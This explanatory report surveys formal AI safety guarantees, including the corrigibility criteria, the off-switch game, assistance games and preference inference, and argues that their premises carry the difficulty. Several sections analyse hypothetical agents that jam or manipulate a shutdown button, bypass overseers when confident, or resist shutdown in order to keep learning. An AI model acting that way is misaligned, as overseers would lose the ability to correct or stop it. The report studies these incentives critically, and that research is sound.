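# How formal safety guarantees for AI move the difficulty into their assumptions

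## What a safety proof promises and what it assumes

A formal safety guarantee for an AI system is a theorem of the form "if these premises hold, the system has this safety property", sometimes with a probability attached. The premises are conditions that the theorem assumes without proof. Researchers have proved guarantees that a machine will let people switch it off, that it will not wreck its surroundings, and that it will stay within limits written down in advance. Unlike testing, which covers only the cases somebody tried, a theorem covers every case that fits its premises, including the ones nobody thought of.

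A proof gives us only as much confidence in its conclusion as we have in its premises. If a system with a correct safety proof does harm anyway, at least one premise was false of that system.

One toy theorem concerns an agent, meaning any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, and a judge that must approve each action before the agent takes it. If the judge never approves a harmful action, and doing nothing is also harmless, then the agent never does harm. The proof takes one line, since the agent takes only approved actions and the judge approves no harmful ones.

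This argument is valid for an agent of any intelligence with any goals, however vicious. It is also useless, because nobody knows how to build a judge that can tell in advance which actions do harm, and building one would already solve most of the problem. This report calls this relocation, meaning that the hard part of a safety problem becomes an assumption of the theorem that is supposed to solve it.

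Moving the difficulty into a premise is progress when the new problem is easier or when somebody can check whether the premise holds, and mathematicians often reduce problems this way. Suppose the agent is a robot arm in a warehouse, the only harm at issue is hitting a person, and the judge approves any movement that stays behind a locked fence. The proof is the same, but its premise is now about a fence, which an inspector can check. Assuming a perfect judge makes no such progress, because "approves nothing harmful" merely restates "does nothing harmful".

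Researchers often point out that a safety guarantee moves the difficulty into its assumptions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, say that adding constraints to a flawed objective "simply shifts the difficulty" from writing the objective to writing the constraints. This may still be worthwhile, since a speed limit is much easier to write down than a full account of good driving. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, considers the proposal to align AI with principles produced by a fair process instead of with one fixed set of values. He finds the proposal more plausible than the alternative, but objects that somebody must now define a fair process. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, considers moving the difficulty an achievement. He proves a theorem about an agent with five separate scores and says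 that the remaining risk is "pushed into evaluation quality", which he regards as ordinary machine learning.

Testing has premises too, but people tend to leave them unstated, while a proof's premises are written down where a critic can find them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. The inference that the car fails less than once in a million miles may no longer hold if human drivers grow used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

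### Agents, utilities and the off switch

Most of these theorems share a few terms. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions from what it has observed. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and the textbook agent follows the policy with the highest average utility. In problems with many steps, the agent collects a reward r at each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … in the standard setup, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) uses to survey learning from recorded data. A reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one when γ is 0.9, and about nine tenths as much when γ is 0.99. Many error bounds include a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second, so they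 get weaker as the agent looks further ahead.

An agent of this sort has an awkward property. Under almost any utility function it does better if it keeps running, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody put that reason there. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a paper mostly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied what it would take to remove the reason. Corrigibility is an agent's readiness to let its overseers correct it, change it or shut it down without resisting. They reduced the matter to an agent with a shutdown button, and set five criteria for its utility function. In plain words:

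1. If someone presses the button, the agent has reason to shut down.
2. The agent has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. The agent has no reason to press the button itself, or to get somebody else to press it.
4. The agent has reason to build helpers and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Apart from all this, the agent pursues its ordinary goal.

The second and third criteria are hard to meet together. Suppose that ordinary work is worth 10 to the agent, that shutting down on request is worth 2, and that the programmers have a one-half chance of pressing the shutdown button. The agent expects 6 if it behaves. If it can jam the button and lose only 1 by doing so, it expects 9, so it jams the button. Now raise the value of shutdown to 20. The agent expects 15 if it behaves, and 20 if it can frighten the programmers into pressing. Soares and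 colleagues proved that when such manipulative actions are available, the agent will prevent the press if the value of shutdown is low enough and cause it if the value is high enough. Making the two values equal removes the incentive in the simplest case, but they knew of no utility function that met all five criteria. Their model also assumes that the programmers already have a utility function that describes safe shutdown, which moves a difficulty into an assumption they call unrealistic.

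Two more terms come from verification, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct. A specification is a mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. A world model is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to the system's actions. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) expresses the claim to prove as E, M ⊨ P, which reads "in environment E, system M satisfies property P". Including E makes the assumptions about the environment explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to come with guarantees of the same kind, always relative to a world model. If a car's world model leaves out ice, a proof about the car applies only to roads without ice.

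### Small average errors and what optimisation does to them

Modern AI systems learn their parts from data, so a theorem about them needs an assumption about how good the learned parts are. It matters a great deal whether that assumption covers typical cases or all cases.

Suppose a system has learned to score histories, which are full records of what the agent has observed and done. The score is exactly right except on one history in a hundred million, where it is off by 1. The mean squared error, the usual measure of average error, is then 0.00000001. A uniform error bound limits how wrong the score can be on every history, so here it must be at least 1. A tester who draws a million histories at random from the training distribution has about a one per cent chance of drawing the bad one.

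The bad history hardly matters as long as histories arrive at random. But an agent that maximises the score searches for histories with high scores, so it will tend to find one whose score is too high by 1.

How bad this gets depends on how far the new policy departs from the training data. Write P(h) for the probability of history h in training, Q(h) for its probability under the new policy, and e(h) for the error of the score on h. Suppose the new policy makes no history more than C times likelier than it was, so that Q(h) ≤ C·P(h). Then:

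E_Q|e| ≤ √(E_Q[e²]), because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares;

E_Q[e²] = Σ Q(h)e(h)² ≤ C·Σ P(h)e(h)² = C·E_P[e²].

Together, the two lines imply that the expected absolute error under the new policy is at most √C times the root mean squared error in training. Jiang and Xie derive their own error bounds from an inequality of this kind. C measures coverage, meaning how well the training data represent the situations the system will bring about. It is 1 when the distribution of situations is the same as in training, and infinite when the new policy reaches a situation that had no chance of appearing in training.

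For a mean squared error of 0.00000001, the root is 0.0001, and the limits come out as follows.

| C | Limit on expected error | An error pattern that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | off by 0.0001 on every history |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | off by 0.01 on one history in 10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 | off by 1 on one history in 100,000,000 |

The third row is the example's score under an agent that has learned to produce the bad history every time. If C is ten billion, the bound is 10, which rules nothing out for scores that run from 0 to 1. A true theorem with such a bound is a vacuous guarantee, and so is one whose premises no relevant system can meet.

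C can reach a hundred million even in a simple case. Suppose the training data come from a policy that tosses a coin between two actions at each step, and the new policy always makes the same choice. The ratio doubles with each step and passes 134 million after 27 steps. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. The problem can be less severe when the relevant error depends only on the current state and action, not on the whole history, because then it matters only how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. In their example with a single state and two actions, the ratio is 2, however long the agent runs.

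Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that a cleverer method cannot, in general, avoid the square root. They studied language models that draw several answers to a question and use a learned reward model, an imperfect score of answer quality, to pick one. For any way of picking, there are cases where the result falls short of a comparison policy by at least a quarter of √C times the root mean squared error. (Their C is an average of the likelihood ratio, while the derivation above uses its largest value.) The common method is to draw N answers and keep the one with the highest score, which can make an answer up to N times more likely. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell. They also designed a method that limits how far it favours answers the model would rarely give. It matches the theoretical limit up to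 a constant factor, and its guarantee does not weaken as N grows. So good engineering can still help, as long as C is moderate.

A uniform error bound would make C irrelevant, since the score would be nearly right wherever the agent went, so theorists like to assume one. But training on sampled data normally makes only the average error small, and the maximum can still be large. Laidlaw and colleagues looked at realistic cases of reward hacking, where a policy does well on the stand-in objective and badly on the real one. In many of them, the two objectives differed by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states, so theorems that need a uniform bound did not apply. In their traffic simulator, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as the cars behave like ordinary human drivers, but not once a learning algorithm optimises average speed. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*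 (Steier, 2026), a survey of guarantees that hold with a stated probability, advises estimating coverage before deploying a system that learns from a fixed data set, and holding off when coverage is poor.

A further premise about learning, called realizability, is that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. Suppose a learner believes that a coin lands heads either one time in four or three times in four, when in fact the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds on the second hypothesis by three, and each tail divides them by three. The learner becomes nearly certain of one false hypothesis, later of the other, and never settles. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) lists this endless oscillation among the problems that can arise without realizability, along with badly calibrated probabilities and arbitrarily bad estimates. Realizability is especially doubtful for an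 agent that is part of its environment, because an exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the agent. Even without realizability, the learner's predictions are worse than those of its best hypothesis by only a bounded amount. Realizability is not always enough, however, and Jiang and Xie cite a proof that one standard learning algorithm can diverge even with infinite data and the right answer among its hypotheses.

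### What the premises are about

Sorting premises by subject helps because different subjects call for different evidence. The toy theorem has premises about at least four subjects, and "the judge is perfect" combines most of them. If the judge is a person, the theorem needs a premise about the human, namely that she pays attention and nobody has fooled her. If the judge is a neural network, the premise is about a learned component and involves coverage and realizability. Either way, the judge must know what an action will lead to, which is a premise about the environment, and somebody must have defined harm, which is the specification. The fifth subject, which is easy to forget, is the machine that runs the system. It must carry out the judge's refusals, and the agent must have no way to act except through the judge.

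The boundary between a system and its environment is not always clear. Verification had its classic successes in areas such as device drivers, where, according to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the interface between the two is well defined. But when a car shares control with its driver, the driver may be part of the environment, the system, or both, so assumptions about the road include assumptions about the driver.

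Still, the sorting shows which premises are in doubt, and the doubts add up. A developer who is 95 per cent sure of each of five premises can be at least 75 per cent sure of the conclusion, since the chance that some premise fails is at most five times five per cent. If she is 99 per cent sure of four premises and 50 per cent sure of the fifth, that minimum falls to 46 per cent, and further work on the first four cannot raise it above 50.

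## The off-switch game and the rational human

Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that would make an agent accept shutdown, and at best got an agent that was indifferent to being shut down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility function without knowing what that function is. When the human reaches for the switch, the robot gets evidence about that function, which under certain premises gives it a positive reason to leave the switch working.

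The game concerns a single action, such as booking an expensive hotel, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first, and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

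A rational human lets the action go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting therefore yields max(U, 0), which the robot values at E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that does not wait must choose on what it already believes, and the best it can get is max(E[U], 0). Since max(U, 0) is never below U and never below 0, its average is never below E[U] and never below 0. Hence:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

So waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, however small either probability is.

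Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human switches the robot off whenever U is −10. Waiting is better because the human's choice depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot would do better to act.

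### The human's mistakes

Now let the human give the wrong answer with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. In the same example, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p.

Acting is still worth 2, so the robot defers only while p, the human's chance of error, is at most 0.4. This limit falls quickly as the robot grows more confident. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that U is +10, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10p, so the limit is 0.05. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that leans towards acting defers only if the human is no more likely to err than the robot believes it would be acting alone. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the human can be wrong at most once in a thousand times. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the limiting case, in which a robot that is certain of U has no reason to wait for a human who is less than perfectly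 rational.

"The Off-Switch Game" does not always count it as a defect when a robot prevents a person from switching it off. Its example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. That seems right, but a robot with misplaced confidence will treat a competent adult the same way.

In their own model of human error, people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The human lets the action go ahead with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less rational human. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to wait is

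Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C),

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's doubt and with how closely the human's choices track U. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the overruling happened at random.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, considered both the normal distribution and this pattern of error unrealistic, and did without them. For any belief and any kind of irrationality, they found, five numbers settle what the robot does: the probability that U is positive, the average of U when it is positive, the average when it is negative, and how often the human decides correctly in each of the two cases. (The formula for waiting in their main theorem has a slip in its last term, but the proof has it right.)

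Their version distinguishes approving a bad action from blocking a good one, two mistakes that a single p combines. For the robot that is 95 per cent sure of +10, acting is worth 9. A careless overseer approves every good action and half of the bad ones. Waiting for her is worth 9.5 − 0.25 = 9.25, so the robot waits. A cautious overseer blocks every bad action but also one good action in ten. Waiting for him is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.55, so the robot acts without asking him. This is sensible if the 95 per cent is well founded, but if it is not, the robot has bypassed the overseer who would have caught every bad action.

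The error rate the robot tolerates also depends on the value it assigns to the bad outcome. If that value is −100 instead of −10, acting is worth 4.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 14.5p, so the robot tolerates an error rate of about 34 per cent instead of 5 per cent.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how small the advantage of asking can be. An assistant called Rob thinks a hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking has an expected value of 40.5. If Alice's answer misleads Rob more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, he does better to book. Alice might misspeak, lie or deceive herself about what she wants, so 1.2 per cent seems a small allowance for error.

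The off-switch game makes the robot uncertain about the human's utility function because nobody could write down the right one. But once the human can err, the robot's deference depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with, so somebody has to get those right instead. This would be progress if a good prior were much easier to write than a good utility function. Perhaps it is, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

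Designers also cannot simply make the robot more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots with more uncertainty than their evidence warranted, and found that past a certain point, extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait but made the robots less useful. Usefulness fell more steeply when the robots had more actions to choose from. But *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot needs some uncertainty to leave its switch alone when the human is boundedly rational.

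The simple comparison of error rates no longer works when there are several robots. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, modelled two robots under one human and found cases where a robot became more inclined to work under supervision as the human became less rational.

The result also depends on assumptions about how the robot reasons. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to a classic theorem, which Neth traces to I. J. Good, that free information never makes an agent foreseeably worse off. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will revise its beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Exact revision is computationally intractable in general, so real machines would only approximate it. Some designers might also want an agent that gives extra weight to worst cases, and such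 an agent can prefer not to receive free information.

### A sign error in the reward function

So far the robot's beliefs have been uncertain but sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens if the programmers make a mistake. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.)

In Carey's games the human's preferences depend on a parameter θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows θ and the robot does not. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe action is worth 1 either way. The human recommends one of them, and the robot draws its own conclusions about θ. But there is a 10 per cent chance that the robot's reward function has a sign error, under which the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, always more than 1. A robot with this error takes the risky action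 regardless of what the human recommends or what it has learned about θ.

In 5 per cent of cases, the fault coincides with θ = 1 and the loss is 50, which takes 2.5 off the expected value of the game. The other 95 per cent of cases can bring at most 2 each, which adds at most 1.9. So the expected value is negative however well the human plays.

Carey then added a shutdown button that the human can use after the robot has chosen the risky action but before the damage occurs. The button made no difference, because the faulty robot expects a large reward from carrying on and has no reason to obey. Hard-coding the response did help, because the robot then shuts down on command whatever it believes. The human can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. This policy yields a value of 1 in the 90 per cent of cases where the robot works properly and 0 in the rest, for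 an expected value of 0.9.

Even this fails if the robot can find a path that avoids the button, since the faulty robot will take it. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly, so the game is worth nothing. A reward equal to what the robot would have received by continuing works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's total reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases that total.

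None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's utility are right. Carey objects that an off switch is meant for when everything else has gone wrong, which may well include those beliefs. If a robot lets people switch it off only when its prior and reward function are free of serious errors, they may be unable to switch it off when they most need to. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the programmers have made large mistakes elsewhere. The robot would also need to have no incentive to remove or evade the module, and Carey leaves open how to arrange that.

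Carey chose the ten per cent figure as an assumption, not as an estimate of how often programmers get a sign wrong. The games show that the guarantee can weaken sharply when this premise fails.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the human has all of the robot's information and also knows U. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and keeps the others: the human is perfectly rational, the human and the robot have the same goal, and asking the human carries no penalty.

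In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| Her system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
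|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. She does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is +2. Their expected payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old-version code without asking and waits only when it has new-version code, the same replies from the human raise the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best the two can do, and it requires the assistant to bypass a perfectly rational human half of the time.

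Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer at no loss if the human observes everything it observes, and that it never needs to defer if it observes everything the human does. Even so, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the game with three system versions (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0), the assistant always defers when the human can see only the first digit of the version number, and the pair's expected payoff is 1. When she can see the full number, the best plan has the assistant run one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3.

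Letting the assistant send messages fixes this if it can pass on everything it has observed. If it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more possible message can turn an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does.

In these games, the assistant bypasses the human because doing so serves her better by her own standards, and a human who understood the game would agree to it in advance. Garber and colleagues caution, however, that the payoffs in such a model may leave out some of what people care about, in which case the policy that scores best in the model may not be best for them. That seems right, and it again raises the question of whether someone has specified the right objective. The examples also show that it is not enough to assume the human is rational. She must have the information the machine has, which becomes less plausible as machines become more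 capable.

### An agent with nothing left to learn

The robot defers because the human's decision about the switch gives it information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted as a limitation that their game has no other source of this information. If it did, the robot might disable the switch, learn about U from that source, and then decide for itself.

MIRI researchers consider this a fundamental objection and call it the problem of fully updated deference. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* states it most fully. Suppose an AI system thinks one of two goals is right and gives each a probability of one half. A compromise between them would score 5 whichever is right. If the system shuts down, the humans, who know the right goal, will pursue it less skilfully than the system would and score 6, so shutting down beats acting now. But the system expects to score 10 if it resists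 shutdown, studies the humans until it knows which goal is right, and then pursues that goal with all its skill. It therefore has a reason to resist now, while it is still uncertain.

Making the system believe that it could never find out which goal is right does not help. The system defers only because it expects human behaviour to reflect the right goal, and if human behaviour does reflect that goal, the system can learn it by watching people. If some of the uncertainty cannot be resolved, the system will maximise the average over the remaining possible goals, as if that average were a fixed goal.

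Whether this is a disaster depends on whether the right goal was among the possibilities. If it was, the system ends up pursuing what people want, and shutting it down would have been a mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the other case with a system that is sure people want the universe full of paperclips and unsure only about the colour. The system has no reason to let people turn it off, though it does have reason to ask them which colour they prefer.

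The same article includes replies from Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game, and answers from Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell objected that the paperclip system is certain of something false, which can happen only if its designers gave every other possibility a probability of zero, and he thought designers should never do that. He argued that while the system remains uncertain, it will act cautiously and ask permission, and that it should ask even before it decides to "keep observing", unless observing is certain to be harmless. Russell also rejected the complaint that learning human values merely pushes the problem up a level. He argued that if somebody asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, supplying an algorithm and proving it correct is a real advance on guessing the answer.

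Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly simpler than the values themselves. But he answered that a system stops investigating when it expects no further evidence worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He expected that any learning rule people now know how to state would by then have settled on something far from what they value. And even if somebody found a perfect rule, the resulting system still wouldn't let people switch it off, though nobody would need to.

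Russell also considered a prior that excludes the true utility function but includes one that is 0.1 per cent different, so that people get at least 99.9 per cent of what they could have had. He argued that this would probably be far better than anything they could manage unaided. It would, but the 99.9 per cent figure describes the outcome after the system has optimised the slightly wrong function, and a small average error in that function does not guarantee such an outcome.

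The two sides disagree less about the theorem than about realizability, which here means whether designers can write a prior that includes something near enough to the truth. Russell's case is strong if they can, and Yudkowsky's is strong if they can't. Nobody has produced such a prior for human values, so on present evidence, uncertainty about the goal looks more like a reason for a system to defer early on than a permanent safeguard.

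### Where the robot's goal comes from

The rules of the game also assume that the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists this first among the assumptions behind the whole approach. Hudson (2026) objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that making an AI agent try to optimise a human's utility is itself "a difficult open problem".

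This may be the most serious criticism, because the theorem describes what a robot with that objective would do but doesn't show how to give a robot the objective. According to Astral Codex Ten, Russell accepted that nobody knows how to do this for systems based on deep learning, but thought future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program.

The theorem is still useful to a designer who gets that far. It shows how a robot can have a reason to accept shutdown without anyone adding one by hand. The robot loses that reason if it is sure of its goal and doubts its overseer's judgment.

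## Assistance games and the human who plays along

The off-switch game covers a single decision. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the general model, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that represents the human's goal. Both players know how likely each value of θ is, but only the human knows the actual value, so the robot must infer it from her actions.

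In an assistance game, the robot helps the human get what she wants without adopting her desires as its own. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her coffee, not want to drink coffee itself. Because the two share a reward, the robot has a reason to learn what she wants, and she has a reason to teach it.

An optimal solution is a pair of policies, one for the human and one for the robot, that together earn the highest expected reward the two could get if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned her goal. In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 each of paperclips and staples. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would infer that she much prefers staples and make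 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gets only 1.00, but the robot infers that she has little preference between them and makes 50 of each, worth 50. So in the optimal pair, she gives up 0.02 to signal her preferences, and the robot interprets the signal correctly.

A designer can program the robot's policy but not the human's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players is "clearly infeasible in reality". A theorem about the best pair of policies therefore applies only if the human is rational and also follows the particular policy that the robot expects of her.

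### One action, several meanings

Suppose Ana is clearing out an office with a robot's help. The papers from an old project are either all rubbish or all worth keeping, and the robot considers the two equally likely. Ana puts a stack of them on the table by the door. If she puts rubbish there nine times in ten and valuable papers one time in ten, the odds are nine to one that the papers are rubbish. But if she uses the table for things to take home, and the figures are the other way round, the odds are nine to one that she wants to keep them.

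Suppose the robot assumes that the table is for rubbish. After three stacks its odds are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, so it is 99.9 per cent sure that it should shred the papers. If Ana leaves things there to take home, the robot is wrong, and every further stack makes it more certain. It also has almost no reason to ask her first, by the arithmetic of the off-switch game.

The robot went wrong because it had the wrong model of Ana. Its prior over goals did not cause the error, since it gave the right goal a probability of one half.

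### Why watching people is not enough

A robot that tries to learn Ana's habits along with her goal will still learn nothing about the papers from the stacks by the door if it starts out considering the two habits equally likely. If the papers are rubbish and she has one habit, that explains what she did exactly as well as if they are valuable and she has the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They split a person's behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns reward functions into policies and so contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Their observer already knows the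 person's policy perfectly, so watching her longer would not help.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this sort of ambiguity, fails here because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. The person might want nothing and just happen to act as she does, she might want at every moment to do exactly what she is doing, or she might hate everything she does and always fail to avoid it. Any sensible explanation (p, R) also has a twin with the reward −R and a planner that treats every reward as its opposite. The two minus signs cancel, so the twin predicts the same behaviour and is almost as simple, but a robot that adopted it would work against everything the person wants.

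Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" programming language for their proof, because how simple an explanation is depends on the language it is written in. They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, but the twin does not depend on that argument.

People can often read each other's goals with some success. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They hope that a small set of such assumptions will let a machine learn the rest from data. The theorem does not rule out machines learning human goals, but it shows that somebody has to supply a premise about the human that no amount of observation can replace.

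### When the model of the human is nearly right

Any model of human behaviour will be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, typically assumes that people choose optimally, or that they choose better actions more often than worse ones.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a learner can be quite wrong about how noisily a person chooses and still rank all policies as that person would. But an arbitrarily small error about the person's discount factor, or about how the world responds to their actions, can lead the learner to infer a reward function almost unrelated to the true one.

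The case of the discount factor is easy to follow. Let Φ be any function that assigns numbers to states. Suppose a person with discount factor γ receives an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever she moves from state s to state s′. Along any path the discounted extras cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state, which she cannot change, so she behaves as before. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 therefore has no way to choose between a reward R and

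R + 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

If her real discount factor is 0.98, the extra term equals 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which cancels, plus a remainder of 0.01Φ(s′). Φ can be arbitrarily large, so this remainder can outweigh R. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidate reward functions might exclude such cases, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward function, which is the realizability assumption again.

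Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also found that a tiny, maliciously placed error in the human model can ruin the inference. But they proved that, under one further condition, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most 2/c times the average divergence between the real human policy and the assumed one. The condition is roughly that once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further does not make the action attractive again, and c measures how strongly this holds. In simulations with several human biases, and with demonstrations from real people, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

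Skalse and Abate object that this proof assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and that it measures error badly. Its measure treats a reward function and its negative as close if both are small, even though they reward opposite behaviour. Hong and colleagues themselves point out that some environments amplify small disagreements between the learned reward and the true one, so they could not bound the robot's performance without knowing where it will work. Their experiments are good evidence that ordinary errors are often tolerable, but they don't guarantee how well a robot will perform if it optimises the learned reward somewhere new.

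### A human who teaches

A person who knows that a robot is watching may act differently to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared literal humans, who just pursue their goal, with pedagogic humans, who choose actions that reveal it. They proved that a robot that mistakes a literal human for a pedagogic one never does better than a robot that makes the opposite mistake.

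Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, make the case for expecting teaching. In their example two blocks already stand one on top of the other. The human adds a block, and then the robot adds one. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. A literal human who wants the wide shape always starts at the side, and one who wants the tall shape starts in either place equally often. If the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability b, then after a block at the side it gives it

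b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b).

For b = 0.2 this is one third, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape, and nothing she can do will get her the wide one. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, at least in the short term.

A teacher would start on top whenever she wanted the tall shape. A robot that expects this takes a block at the side as proof that she wants the wide shape, whatever it believed before. If people want the wide shape one time in five, the two players build the right shape this often:

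| | Robot expects a literal human | Robot expects a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Human teaches | 80% | 100% |
| Human is literal | 80% | 60% |

Lazarski and Fisac proved that perfect coordination is possible whenever each goal has actions that the human would choose only for that goal and that don't reduce her reward. After one such action, the robot is certain of the goal, and the pair does as well as if the robot had known it from the start. The robot is corrigible in the sense that the human can steer it to any goal on its list. This sense of corrigibility doesn't include accepting shutdown, and the game has no off switch.

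The theorem makes strong assumptions about the human. She and the robot know the same prior, and she chooses her action by working out how a naive robot would respond to it. In the limit she is also perfectly rational, so she acts on the slightest advantage. This matters in the block example when b is below one third, where she prefers the side only because she imagines a naive robot that sometimes errs at random. If it never erred, she would fail to get the wide shape either way and would have no reason to send the signal. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method by computing the robot's beliefs in the block task, without human participants.

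Milli and Dragan did use data from people. Sixty participants moved through grids in which each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous. Some played for points, while others knew that a learner would see their route and that the learner's score would be added to their own. Even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching guessed the rules correctly slightly less often than the literal robot, though the difference was not statistically significant. The robot that expected teaching did no better when given a model that predicted people more accurately. Milli and Dragan warn against trading the problem of specifying an objective for an equally hard problem of "human specification".

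Lazarski and Fisac reply that a robot that expects teaching responds more to what people do, even if its model of them is inaccurate. The block example partly supports them. A user who learns the convention can get either shape from the robot that expects teaching, but no user can get the wide shape from the literal one. So their case is strongest where people use the same robot long enough to learn its conventions.

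### A human who runs an algorithm

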